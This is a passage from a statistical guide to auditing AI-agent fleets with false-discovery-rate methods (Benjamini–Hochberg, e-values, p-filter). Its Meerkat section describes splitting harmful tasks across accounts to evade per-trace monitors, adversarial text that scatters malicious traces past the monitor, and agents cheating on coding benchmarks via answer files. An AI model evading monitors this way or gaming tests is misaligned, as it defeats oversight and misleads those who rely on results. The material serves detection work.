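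The auditor could also group the tests by action type, giving 50 families of 10,000 agents each. If the auditor selected 5 action types, the level within each would be 0.05 × 5/50 = 0.005. Benjamini and Bogomolov advise grouping by whichever dimension matters most for the conclusions. They criticise a brain-imaging study for selecting brain locations and then reporting its findings by genetic variant. An auditor would make the same mistake by selecting agents and then reporting that "refunds are unsafe across the fleet".

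### Controlling several layers at once

Some audits need to report agents and action types together. Analyzing each separately and keeping only the findings that pass both doesn't preserve the false discovery rate guarantee for either, because the discarded findings may be mostly true, which would leave a higher proportion of false findings among those that remain.

Barber and Ramdas (2015), in *The p-filter*, solve this by choosing all the thresholds jointly. With a 5% target at each layer, the method runs as follows:

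1. Set the thresholds for individual tests, agents and action types to 0.05.
2. Keep a test only if its own p-value, its agent's combined p-value and its action type's combined p-value are all within their thresholds.
3. Count the tests, agents and action types that remain. Lower each threshold to 0.05 times the share remaining at that layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the thresholds stop changing.

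Suppose the process ends with 800 tests, spread over 80 agents and 20 action types. The final thresholds are then:

| Layer | Total | Remaining | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tests | 500,000 | 800 | 0.00008 |
| Agents | 10,000 | 80 | 0.0004 |
| Action types | 50 | 20 | 0.02 |

If the p-values are valid and positively dependent, the method keeps the FDR at or below 5% at every layer. An action type counts as a false finding here only if no agent deviates on it. The method doesn't control the average share of false findings within accused agents, so it complements the two-stage procedure but doesn't replace it.

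The p-filter never flags more tests than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does at the same level, and often flags fewer. Barber and Ramdas compared the methods on a simulated 100 × 100 grid, where most of the real effects formed two blocks and 15 stood alone in their row and column. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure was best at finding the isolated effects, but it flagged many rows and columns that contained no effect. A two-stage analysis by row controlled the false discovery rate for rows but not for columns. The p-filter controlled it for rows, columns and individual tests, with similar power to detect individual effects.

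### Evidence spread across sessions

All of these methods start from a p-value for each test, and testing each session alone misses some deviations. For the agent that claims to skip payment confirmation in 2% of sessions, a session with a skip has a p-value of 0.02, which is far too high to remain significant after correction for thousands of tests. If 16 of 200 sessions have skips, combining the session p-values with Simes' method gives 0.25, while counting the skips and testing the total gives 0.000003. An auditor with the raw records should therefore add up the evidence across sessions before computing a p-value.

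Counts are useful only if the auditor knows which unit to count. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who split a harmful task across many user accounts so that every transcript looks benign. A monitor that scores one transcript at a time can't detect this, however well it is calibrated.

In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues present Meerkat, a system built for this problem. Meerkat takes a collection of traces, each the record of one agent run or conversation, and a rule in ordinary language, such as "model answers cannot be combined to do harm". It groups similar traces into a hierarchy of clusters. An AI agent then explores the clusters, compares suspicious traces and looks for a "witness", a set of traces that together break the rule. For example, a request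 for a script that encrypts files and a request for a web page demanding payment look harmless separately but amount to ransomware together. Meerkat outputs a verdict on the collection, the candidate witnesses, and a score for each trace.

The test collections held between 3 and 600 traces. In the misuse tests, each collection had six traces from one split-up attack among about 20 or 100 times as many benign ones. The table gives average precision with the model Qwen3.5. Average precision is 1 if all violating traces rank above all others. For random ranking, it is roughly the share of traces that violate the rule (0.01 for 6 in 600).

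| Collection | Meerkat | Monitor scoring each trace alone | Agent without clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse, about 120 traces | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Cyber misuse, about 600 traces | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Biological misuse, about 120 traces | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Biological misuse, about 600 traces | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Cheating on coding tests (ImpossibleBench), 100 traces | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
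| Cheating on coding tests (TRACE), 100 traces | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.20 |

On the larger misuse collections, the per-trace monitor did no better than chance. Where a single trace can reveal the cheating, as in the last two rows, looking across traces helped much less or not at all. The agent without clustering did far better than Meerkat on the large cyber collections, and with a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, it also scored higher on the small ones (0.84 against 0.45). These results contradict Stein and colleagues' claim that Meerkat outperforms both monitors and simpler agents in all their settings. Meerkat is also vulnerable to attack. On ten cyber cases, adding text designed to scatter the malicious traces across clusters cut its average precision from 0.10 to 0.01.

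Meerkat's scores are not p-values, and its search creates its own multiple testing problem. A collection of 600 traces contains 179,700 pairs and almost 36 million sets of three, so some innocent sets will look suspicious by chance. An auditor could deal with this by scoring each collection by its most suspicious set and computing a conformal p-value against collections known to be benign, though gathering enough of these would be very expensive. The auditor could also then accuse only the collection as a whole, not any one session in it.

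### Mixing different kinds of agents

Even with agents as the unit, the auditor has to decide which agents belong in one family. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 agents run on a new model and include 90 of the 100 deviators, while the other 9,000 run on an old model. The auditor treats all 10,000 as one family and accuses 80 agents, 5% of them falsely. If the auditor catches deviators on both models equally often, about 0.5% of the accused agents on the new model are falsely accused, compared with 32% of those on the old one.

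In *Simultaneous inference*, Efron (2008) warns that pooling tests from different classes can be too lenient for one class and too strict for another. The paper's main example compares brain scans of dyslexic and non-dyslexic children at 15,443 locations. A combined analysis at a 10% FDR found 198 differences, 9 of them in the back half of the brain. Separate analyses found 281 in the front half and none in the back.

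Efron finds that splitting a family of tests into classes does little to weaken the overall FDR guarantee. This holds for a few large classes, but not when each of 10,000 agents is its own class, which is how an auditor ends up accusing 495 innocent agents. The auditor also needs to fix the classes before seeing the results, since redrawing them afterward is a way to manipulate the outcome.

### Copies of one model

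If all 10,000 agents are copies of one model with the same instructions and tools, and none keeps memory between sessions, they follow a single policy. The auditor can then pool their records to test one null hypothesis, with no correction for the number of copies.

Pooling sessions across copies makes the test far more sensitive. Suppose every copy skips confirmation in 2.5% of sessions instead of the claimed 2%. With 200 sessions per copy, testing each agent separately would flag a handful at most. In the pooled record of 2 million sessions, the skip rate would be about 50 standard errors above the claimed rate. Tiny labelling errors will also affect a test this sensitive, so the auditor would need to measure them first.

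Counting copies separately can also make a list of accused agents look more accurate than it is. Suppose 76 of 80 accused agents are copies of one deviating configuration, and the other 4 are innocent and each have their own configuration. The false share is 5% when counted by agent but 80% when counted by configuration, because 4 of the 5 accused configurations are innocent. The same problem arose with the 1,000 sessions.

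However, agents should not be treated as one suspect just because they share a model. Stein and colleagues used Meerkat to audit 1,264 successful traces from seven entries on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of how well agents work at a computer's command line. Three entries ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, in different scaffolds, the software that supplies a model's instructions and tools. The audit confirmed cheating in 9 of 364 traces from the top-ranked entry, whose scaffold had given the model files containing the answers. It found none in 331 traces from another entry and one failed attempt to cheat in 62 traces from the third. The right suspect was the scaffold, or the developer who wrote it, because accusing the model would have been unfair to the other two entries.

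A sensible default is to treat each configuration, meaning a model together with its scaffold and instructions, as one unit to test. Copies need separate tests if they keep memory, serve different customers or could have been tampered with individually. The auditor can then test configurations first, copies within them next, and action types last. Zhang describes TreeBH, a method for such hierarchies that multiplies the level by the share selected at each step. Suppose the fleet has 40 configurations with 250 copies each, and the auditor selects 4 configurations. With a 5% target at every step, the level for testing copies within each selected configuration is 0.05 × 4/40 = 0.005. If the auditor then selects 25 of the 250 copies in one configuration, the level for their action types is 0.05 × 4/40 × 25/250 = 0.0005.

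## The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and correlated agents

The Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure turns a fleet's p-values into a list of accused agents:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, and write p₍ₖ₎ for the kth smallest.
2. Find the largest k for which p₍ₖ₎ ≤ αk/m.
3. Accuse the k agents with the smallest p-values. If no k qualifies, accuse nobody.

Suppose an auditor tests ten agents at an FDR of 5%. Five of the p-values are above 0.05, and the table shows the other five.

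| Rank k | p-value | BH threshold, 0.05k/10 | Within threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |

The thresholds for ranks 6 to 10 run from 0.030 to 0.050, and each of the remaining p-values exceeds its threshold. The largest qualifying k is therefore 5, and the auditor accuses five agents, including one whose p-value of 0.017 is above the threshold for its own rank. With the Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.005, the auditor would accuse only one agent. Holm's method gives the same result because it stops at the second p-value, 0.008, which exceeds 0.05/9.

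BH can accuse an agent that misses its own threshold because the procedure can be seen as a search for a single cutoff for the whole fleet. If all m agents were innocent, accusing every agent with a p-value of at most t would put about mt of them on the list. Dividing mt by the number of agents accused gives a rough estimate of the false discovery proportion, and BH uses the largest cutoff that keeps this estimate at or below α. With a cutoff of 0.017, three agents are accused and the estimate is 10 × 0.017/3, or 5.7%. Raising the cutoff to 0.024 adds two agents and lowers the estimate to 10 × 0.024/5, or 4.8%, because the number accused grows proportionally more than the cutoff. Zhang warns that the true proportion in a given audit can be higher than the estimate.

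An auditor can also report an adjusted p-value for each agent, which is the lowest FDR level at which BH would flag it. For the five agents, these are 0.010, 0.040, 0.0475, 0.0475 and 0.048, so at an FDR level of 4% BH would flag only the first two. An adjusted p-value is not the probability that the agent is innocent.

Whether the auditor accuses an agent depends on the other agents' p-values. If the fourth and fifth p-values had been 0.021 and 0.026, the auditor would have accused only two agents, and the agent with 0.017 would not have been accused, even though the evidence against it was the same. An accuser can exploit this by adding agents that are easy to accuse, which loosens the threshold for the rest. This practice is similar to selective reporting.

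### What the fleet of 10,000 gains

For a list of 80 agents in the running example, the BH threshold is 0.0004, which is 80 times the Bonferroni threshold. Whether the list gets that long depends on how many actions each agent's record contains. Suppose each record has 100 actions, enough for a single test at the 5% level to have 80% power. If the test statistics are normal, BH then detects only about 11 of the 100 deviators, compared with 4 for Bonferroni. With 230 actions per agent, BH detects about 76 and Bonferroni about 38. BH benefits more from the extra data because each deviator it detects raises the threshold for the rest.

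Zhang describes a weighted version of the procedure for auditors who have good reason to suspect some agents more than others. It divides each p-value by a weight, and the weights average 1 across the fleet. If 1,000 agents run on a new and untested model, the auditor might give each of them a weight of 5.5 and each of the other 9,000 a weight of 0.5. With 80 accusations, the p-value threshold would be 0.0022 for agents on the new model and 0.0002 for the rest. The auditor needs to set the weights without looking at the p-values, for example by basing them on an earlier audit.

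### Why the guarantee holds for independent agents

If we replaced one innocent agent's p-value with zero and left the others unchanged, BH would accuse some number of agents, R′. This number is at least one and depends only on the other agents' p-values. BH accuses the innocent agent exactly when its real p-value is at most αR′/m, and in that case it accuses R′ agents in total.

If the agents are independent, knowing R′ reveals nothing about the innocent agent's own p-value. Its chance of being accused is therefore at most αR′/m. An accusation would add 1/R′ to the false discovery proportion, so the agent's expected contribution is at most

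(αR′/m) × (1/R′) = α/m

R′ cancels. If R′ is 80, the innocent agent has a 0.0004 chance of adding 1/80. If R′ is 10, it has a 0.00005 chance of adding 1/10. Either way, the expected contribution is 0.000005. Adding up the contributions of all m₀ innocent agents gives

FDR ≤ α × m₀/m

For the running fleet, this is again 4.95%. The only assumption about the deviators is that their p-values are independent of the innocent agents'.

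### Estimating how many agents are innocent

The factor m₀/m means that BH is stricter than it needs to be when many agents deviate. If half the fleet deviates, an auditor who asks for 5% gets 2.5%, and misses some deviators as a result. The statistician John Storey's remedy is to estimate the share of innocent agents from the large p-values, few of which belong to deviators:

π̂₀ = (1 + number of p-values above λ) / ((1 − λ)m)

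The auditor fixes λ in advance, often at 0.5, and runs BH at level α/π̂₀, with the p-value cutoff capped at λ. With λ = 0.5, about half of the innocent agents should have p-values above 0.5, so doubling the number of p-values above 0.5 estimates how many agents are innocent. A lower λ includes more deviators in the count and inflates the estimate, while a higher λ leaves fewer p-values to count and makes the estimate noisier.

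The gain is larger when deviation is more common. With 100 deviators among 10,000 agents, the estimate is about 0.99 and the level rises from 5% to 5.05%. With 5,000 deviators and 100 actions per agent, the estimate is about 0.52, which is slightly too high because some deviators have p-values above 0.5. The level rises to 9.7%, and the audit catches about 3,850 deviators instead of about 3,300. Zhang proves that the method keeps the FDR within α when innocent agents' p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The proof does not cover correlated agents, or an auditor who tries several values of λ and keeps the one that gives the longest list.

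An auditor can use the same estimate to grade one agent's decisions. Cho and colleagues consider a coding agent that changes a product to increase user engagement, when only noisy experiments are available to judge whether each change worked. They treat "this change was an improvement" as the null hypothesis for each decision, so the estimated share of true nulls becomes an upper bound on the agent's success rate. Their estimator replaces p-values with e-values and allows decisions to depend on one another. In a simple setting with one e-value per decision, they show that its bound is never higher than Storey's.

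### When correlation is harmless

Agents in a fleet are rarely independent. They may share a model, a set of reference runs or a series of difficult customers. Correlation matters because the proof relied on R′ being unrelated to the innocent agent's p-value. It is harmful when an innocent agent tends to look guilty when the list is short, since a false accusation then makes up a larger share of the list.

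The condition called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS) rules this out. It requires that when an innocent agent looks more suspicious, the rest of the fleet does not tend to look less suspicious. More exactly, take any event that remains true when p-values rise, such as "the auditor accuses at most 20 agents". For every innocent agent, the probability of that event given the agent's p-value must never fall as that p-value rises. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that under PRDS, BH keeps the same bound as under independence, α × m₀/m.

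For one-sided tests with normal test statistics, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate if no innocent agent's statistic is negatively correlated with that of any other agent, innocent or deviating. Testing the whole fleet on one random sample of tasks often creates positive correlation, because a hard sample makes every agent look worse. Agents that draw work from one queue may be negatively correlated. If one agent gets most of the difficult customers, the others get fewer, so its record looks more suspicious and theirs look cleaner.

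### The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction

For an auditor who can't rule out harmful correlation, Benjamini and Yekutieli offer a stricter version of the procedure (BY). It runs BH at level α/Hₘ, where

Hₘ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

For 10,000 tests Hₘ is about 9.8, so a 5% target becomes 0.51%.

The sum comes from a worst-case calculation that divides the range of p-values from 0 to α into m bands of width α/m. BH can flag an agent whose p-value falls in the kth band only if it flags at least k agents in total, so each innocent agent flagged from that band adds at most 1/k to the false discovery proportion. An innocent agent's p-value falls in each band with probability α/m, so its expected contribution is at most (α/m) × Hₘ, however the agents depend on one another. Summed over all innocent agents, this bound means that plain BH at 5% could have an FDR as high as 48% in the running fleet.

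Under BY, an auditor can accuse 80 agents only if they all have p-values of about 0.00004 or less. With 230 actions per agent and independent records, the auditor would catch about 52 deviators, compared with 76 under BH. BY's threshold for a list of k agents is Bonferroni's multiplied by k and divided by 9.8, so BY is stricter than Bonferroni for lists of fewer than ten. Bonferroni is therefore the better choice for an auditor who expects to catch only a few deviators, and it is also valid under any dependence.

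*Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* (2026) calls BY often overly conservative in practice. Only contrived forms of dependence bring its FDR up to the target, and Xu and Ramdas (2024), in *More powerful multiple testing under dependence via randomization*, use this slack to improve it. Their version draws one random number U between 0 and 1 and replaces k in the threshold with k/U, rounded down. The thresholds at least double in half of all audits. The list is never shorter than BY's, and the FDR guarantee still holds for any dependence. The drawback is that who is accused then depends partly on chance, and redrawing U until a particular agent appears on the list would void the guarantee. The auditor should therefore commit to a way of generating U before seeing any results. Another option is e-BH, which uses e-values and needs no correction for dependence.

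### Between harmless and worst-case correlation

Many audits fall between these two cases. For example, the test of the purchasing agent's fair coin was two-sided, because favouring either supplier would count as a deviation. Two-sided tests can violate PRDS even when all the correlations between agents are positive. Still, statisticians believed for about twenty years that BH controlled the FDR for two-sided tests with normal test statistics, whatever their correlations, and simulations supported this belief.

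Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, disproved this with a counterexample that the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90 minutes. In the counterexample, 96% of the hypotheses are true nulls, and a common factor shifts their test statistics one way and those of the real effects the other way. Some values of the factor make both the nulls more extreme and the real effects easier to detect. The extra detections loosen the rejection threshold when more nulls are close to it. At a target of 1%, the FDR exceeds 1.04% once the number of tests is large enough.

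The excess can be larger than that. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) constructs cases for every target level. At a 5% target, the FDR can come arbitrarily close to a value of at least 6.3% for two-sided tests and at least 8.1% for one-sided tests. At a 1% target, the corresponding lower bounds are 1.36% and 1.83%. The one-sided cases need negative correlation between innocent and deviating agents. The ratio of the true FDR to the target grows very slowly but without limit as the target shrinks.

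In the other direction, Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, proves an upper limit that holds for any number of normal tests with any correlations. For two-sided tests it is

FDR ≤ u(1 + log(1/u)), where u = e × α × m₀/m and e ≈ 2.718

At a 5% target, this limit is about 40% for the running fleet, which is too loose to be useful. To guarantee 5% this way, the auditor would have to run BH at about 0.32%, which is stricter than BY's 0.51%. Wei's limit is better than BY's only above roughly 3 million tests.

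The known cases suggest that ordinary correlation raises the FDR much less than these limits allow. Wei also gives an example with 199 true nulls, mildly correlated with one another and negatively correlated with one real effect. The FDR is just under 5% at a 5% target and about 0.505% at a 0.5% target. Bad p-values are a greater risk for an auditor. In the earlier example, when 1% of compliant sessions were mislabelled, more than 60% of the flagged agents were innocent.

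### Ten thousand identical copies

Even when BH controls the FDR exactly, correlation can make a single audit go badly wrong. Suppose all 10,000 agents are innocent copies of one model that always respond identically to the same input. An auditor who doesn't know this tests each one on the same random sample of tasks. Every copy produces the same record and gets the same p-value, p.

BH compares the largest p-value with 0.05 × 10,000/10,000, which is 0.05. If p is 0.05 or less, the auditor accuses the whole fleet. Otherwise p also exceeds all the smaller thresholds, and the auditor accuses nobody. So 95% of audits accuse nobody and 5% accuse only innocent agents, which makes the FDR exactly 5%. The copies satisfy PRDS, so the guarantee applies. But the auditor still accuses 500 innocent agents on average, the same as with no correction.

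Adding real deviators doesn't help. If 100 agents deviate so blatantly that their p-values are practically zero, and the other 9,900 are identical innocent copies, then 95% of audits flag exactly those 100. The other 5% flag all 10,000 agents, of which 99% are innocent, so the FDR is 4.95%.

The choice of procedure makes an enormous difference here. With no deviators in the fleet, the chance of accusing everyone is as follows.

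| Procedure, with a 5% target | Chance of accusing all 10,000 innocent copies |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.0005% |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 0.51% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 5% |
| BH with Storey's estimate, λ = 0.5 | 50% |

Storey's method fails because the copies' p-values all fall on the same side of λ. Whenever their shared p-value is 0.5 or less, none lie above λ, so the method estimates that almost no agents are innocent and flags the entire fleet. Its FDR is 50%, ten times the target.

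Real data show a milder version of the same pattern. *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* (Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues, 2025) applied BH to hundreds of thousands of simulated and real biological datasets, arranged so that every null hypothesis was true. Typically more than 95% of the datasets gave no findings, as the guarantee requires. In the rest, BH sometimes falsely rejected as many as 20% of the hypotheses tested. In data on about 65 metabolites, which are more strongly correlated, it sometimes falsely rejected about 85%.

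A long list therefore does not prove that any of the accused agents are guilty. The earlier inference that 575 failed tests are too many for an innocent fleet is not proof either, because it assumed that the tests were independent. Kanduri and colleagues suggest checking whether the findings are strongly correlated with one another and repeating the analysis on control data with no real effects. An auditor could run the whole audit many times on vetted agents that share the fleet's models and tasks, and count how often it produces a list this long.

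Kanduri and colleagues recommend BY as a compromise because it produced fewer and smaller bursts of false findings while keeping reasonable power. But their comparison overstates BY's advantage. They picked about 60 of the roughly 160 datasets because BH had produced many false findings on them.

### Controlling the false discovery proportion itself

An auditor who will run only one audit may care less about the average proportion of false accusations than about the chance of a very bad list. *False discovery exceedance* control limits that chance:

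P(FDP > γ) ≤ δ

The auditor chooses γ and δ. With γ = 10% and δ = 5%, at least 95% of audits would produce lists that are no more than 10% false. Setting γ to zero gives familywise control. Setting δ to 50% controls the median of the false discovery proportion, as *Resampling-based multi-resolution false discovery exceedance control* (2025) points out. Median control would give no protection in a fleet of identical copies, where the median is zero even though one audit in 20 goes badly wrong.

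FDR control alone gives only a weak limit of this kind. Lehmann and Romano (2005), in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, note that a procedure with an FDR of at most q satisfies P(FDP > γ) ≤ q/γ. For BH at 5%, the chance that more than 10% of the list is false could therefore be as high as 50%. It is much lower if the agents are independent and the list is long. In the running example, a list of about 80 accusations includes about 4 innocent agents on average, and the chance that it includes nine or more, which would put the false share above 10%, is about 2%. *New procedures controlling the false discovery proportion via Romano-Wolf's heuristic* (2013) shows that BH controls the proportion itself in very large families if dependence is weak, but may not if dependence is strong.

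An exceedance guarantee limits how often the proportion of false accusations in a list exceeds γ, but not by how much. With 9,900 identical innocent copies and 100 blatant deviators, plain BH meets the target of γ = 10% and δ = 5%, because only 5% of its lists are more than 10% false. Those lists, however, include every innocent agent in the fleet. An auditor who finds that risk unacceptable needs a much smaller δ, or a procedure that happens to perform better than its guarantee.

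Lehmann and Romano's own procedure does much better in this case. It goes through the p-values from the smallest upward and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The threshold for the kth p-value is

(⌊γk⌋ + 1)δ / (m + ⌊γk⌋ + 1 − k)

where ⌊γk⌋ is γk rounded down, the number of false accusations that a list of k agents can contain. With γ = 10% and δ = 5%, the first nine thresholds are the same as Holm's, because a list of nine or fewer has no room for an error. At the tenth, the numerator doubles. The 80th threshold is about 0.000045, roughly nine times stricter than BH's.

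The procedure allows innocent agents to be correlated with one another in any way, as long as their p-values remain valid whatever the deviators' p-values are. In the fleet with 9,900 identical copies and 100 blatant deviators, it would accuse everyone in about one audit in 18,000, compared with one in 20 for BH. But it has less power, and with independent agents and 230 actions each, it would catch about 53 deviators instead of 76. Lehmann and Romano provide a version that doesn't need the condition on dependence, which divides the thresholds by about 7.5 in a fleet of this size.

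Another way to control exceedance is to start with a stricter list and add agents to it, which *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) calls augmentation. If Bonferroni at 5% flags 38 agents, there is at least a 95% chance that all of them are deviators. The auditor can then add the next four agents in order of p-value. Even if all four are innocent, the false share is 4/42, or 9.5%. The guarantee is sound, but it would be hard to defend to the operators of those four agents. They were added because the list had room for errors, and their p-values did not have to meet any threshold.

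If the harm to each innocent party matters most, the auditor can limit the number of false accusations instead of their share of all accusations. Lehmann and Romano show that if the auditor accuses every agent with a p-value of at most jδ/m, the chance of j or more false accusations is at most δ, however the p-values depend on one another. With j = 5 and δ = 5%, the threshold for the fleet of 10,000 is 0.000025, and at least 95% of audits would accuse no more than four innocent agents. With 230 actions per agent, the auditor would catch about 51 deviators, nearly as many as with BY.

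## e-values and the e-BH procedure

BH needs independent or positively dependent p-values. BY works without that condition, but its thresholds are almost ten times stricter. E-values need neither the condition nor the stricter thresholds. An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from an agent's record, whose expected value is at most 1 if the agent follows its claimed policy. A large e-value is evidence that the agent deviates from that policy.

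*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) explains the definition as a bet. The auditor pays one dollar for a contract that pays out e dollars once the agent's record is known. If the operator's claim is true, the contract pays at most one dollar on average, so an operator who believes the claim should be willing to sell the contract for a dollar. If the contract pays 210 dollars, either the auditor was very lucky or the claim is false.

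An innocent agent's e-value can reach 20 at most 5% of the time, because if it did so more often, those occasions alone would push its average above the limit of 1. Accusing a single agent when its e-value is 20 or more is therefore a valid test at the 5% level.

### A bet against a 2% skip rate

Take again the agent that claims to skip payment confirmation in 2% of sessions. The auditor suspects that the true rate is nearer 6% and bets on each session in turn. A skip multiplies the stake by 0.06/0.02, which is 3, and any other session multiplies it by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.959. Each factor is a likelihood ratio, the probability of what happened under the suspected rate divided by its probability under the claimed one. If the claim is true, the average factor is

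0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × (0.94/0.98) = 0.06 + 0.94 = 1

so the auditor neither gains nor loses on average. If the true rate is below 2%, the auditor loses. After 12 skips in 200 sessions, the stake has grown to

e = 3¹² × (0.94/0.98)¹⁸⁸ ≈ 210

An agent with 4 skips, the number the claim predicts, would have left the auditor with about 2 cents.

The p-value for the 12 skips was 0.0008, but its reciprocal, about 1,270, is not comparable to the e-value of 210. Ramdas and Wang compare that reciprocal to the winnings from the best bet picked in hindsight, which no one could actually have placed. The auditor must likewise choose the 6% before seeing the record. Because 12 skips in 200 is exactly 6%, 210 is the most that a bet on any single rate could have earned here. An auditor who always picked the rate afterwards would report this maximum for every agent, and its average for innocent agents is more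 than 1.

A bet on 6% would also usually miss an agent that skips 3% of sessions, because in the long run it makes money only against agents that skip more than about 3.7%. The auditor can hedge by splitting the dollar equally among bets on 3%, 4%, 6% and 10%. The total payout is still an e-value, and it is always at least a quarter of what the best of the four bets would have paid on the whole dollar.

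Multiplying the factors is valid if the sessions are independent, or more generally if the chance of a skip in each session is at most 2% whatever happened in earlier ones. Multiplying is not valid when each customer opens two sessions and the agent treats both alike. The auditor can then compute one e-value from the customers' first sessions and another from their second sessions, and average them. An average of e-values is an e-value however they depend on one another. With 6 skips among 100 customers, the two e-values and their average are all 14.5, which is too low to accuse even an agent tested alone.

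Reference runs can supply an e-value when the claim states no rate. The auditor gives the agent's run and n reference runs non-negative suspicion scores and computes

e = (n + 1) × (agent's score) / (sum of all n + 1 scores)

If the agent is innocent and its run is exchangeable with the others, its expected share of the total is 1/(n + 1), so the expected e-value is 1. Suppose 999 reference runs average 3 points, none scores above 80, and the agent scores 90. Its e-value is about 29, and its conformal p-value is 0.001. Ramdas and Wang show that this e-value never exceeds the reciprocal of the p-value. It also can't exceed n + 1, so it doesn't solve the shortage of reference runs in a large fleet.

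A claim can be about an average, for example that an agent's orders cost at most 50 dollars on average. The mean cost of a fixed set of orders, divided by 50, is then an e-value for any distribution of costs and any dependence between orders. It is weak evidence, though, since a mean of 150 dollars gives an e-value of only 3.

### How e-BH works and why dependence doesn't matter

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced e-BH, the counterpart of BH for e-values:

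1. Sort the m e-values from largest to smallest, and write e₍ₖ₎ for the kth largest.
2. Find the largest k for which e₍ₖ₎ ≥ m/(αk).
3. Accuse the k agents with the largest e-values. If no k qualifies, accuse nobody.

With ten agents and a 5% target, the thresholds are 200, 100, 66.7, 50 and so on. If the four largest e-values are 260, 90, 70 and 45 and the rest are below 10, the auditor accuses three agents. The agent with 90 is accused despite missing the second threshold because the agent with 70 meets the third, which can also happen with BH. e-BH is the same as running BH on the reciprocals of the e-values, but its guarantee is different.

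The proof is short. Suppose e-BH accuses R agents. Each of them has an e-value of at least m/(αR), so 1/R is at most αe/m for every accused agent. An innocent agent on the list adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, and an innocent agent off the list adds nothing. Therefore

FDP ≤ the sum of αeᵢ/m over all innocent agents i

Each innocent agent's e-value has an expected value of at most 1. Taking expectations of both sides gives

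FDR ≤ α × m₀/m

This is the same bound as for BH with independent agents.

The e-BH proof holds even when the agents' e-values are dependent. Its last step relies on the expected value of a sum being the sum of the expected values, which is true whether or not the terms are related. The proof for BH had to assume that an innocent agent's p-value was unrelated to the length of the list. The e-BH proof doesn't need this assumption because the inequality removes the length of the list before any averaging.

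The same inequality holds for every α at once, so an auditor can look at the lists for 1%, 5% and 10% before choosing a level. The false share divided by the chosen level still averages at most 1, which BH does not guarantee in general.

The e-BH procedure can still accuse every agent in a fleet of innocent, identical copies. Suppose 10,000 such copies all produce the same record of 200 sessions. e-BH accuses them all if their shared e-value is at least 20, which requires at least 10 skips and happens in about 0.75% of audits. BH accuses them all if there are at least 8 skips, which happens in about 5% of audits. Although e-BH does not detect that the agents are copies, it makes this error less often than BH because its e-values reach the threshold less often than the guarantee allows.

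### What a large fleet costs

An auditor testing a single agent can accuse it if its e-value is at least 20, so an e-value of 210 is more than enough. In a fleet of 10,000, the threshold is 200,000/k, where k is the number of agents accused, so the auditor can accuse the same agent only as part of a list of at least 951. With BH and the p-value from the same record, a list of 158 would be enough. To accuse only this agent in a fleet of this size, the auditor would need 19 skips in 200 sessions using e-values, or 16 using p-values.

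These thresholds look forbidding, but evidence multiplies from session to session, so the cost of a larger fleet is only logarithmic. Against an agent that really skips 6% of sessions, the natural logarithm of the stake grows on average by

0.06 × ln 3 + 0.94 × ln(0.94/0.98) ≈ 0.0267 per session

Dividing the logarithm of the threshold by this rate gives the length of record at which a typical deviator reaches it.

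| Agents in the fleet | e-value for a lone accusation | Natural logarithm | Sessions needed (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3.0 | 110 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 7.6 | 280 |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 12.2 | 460 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 16.8 | 630 |

Each hundredfold increase in fleet size adds about 170 sessions to the number required per agent. Lazzeroni and Ray's figures for the Bonferroni correction showed the same slow growth. The requirement falls as more agents are flagged. With 80 flagged, the threshold is 2,500 and the typical deviator needs about 290 sessions.

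To compare the procedures, suppose each of the 10,000 agents has 400 recorded sessions, the 100 deviators all skip 6% of the time, and the agents are independent. The table gives expected counts at a 5% target.

| Procedure | Skips needed for an accusation | Deviators caught | Innocent agents accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 24 | 53 | 0.03 |
| BY | 22 | 69 | 0.3 |
| e-BH | 22 | 69 | 0.3 |
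| BH | 20 | 83 | 2.1 |

Even when the auditor bets on exactly the right rate, e-BH catches 14 fewer deviators than BH and no more than BY. Its false discovery rate is about 0.4%, far below the 5% the auditor was willing to accept. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) describes this as a common problem that greatly hinders the procedure's use.

### Turning p-values into e-values

An auditor who already has p-values can convert them with a calibrator, a decreasing function f whose average over p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 is at most 1. One example is

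f(p) = 1/√p − 1

Converting the p-value of 0.0008 gives an e-value of about 35, compared with 210 from the likelihood ratio. The loss is worse at the thresholds that matter in a fleet. For a list of 80, an agent would need a p-value of about 0.00000016, whereas BH requires 0.0004 and BY requires 0.00004.

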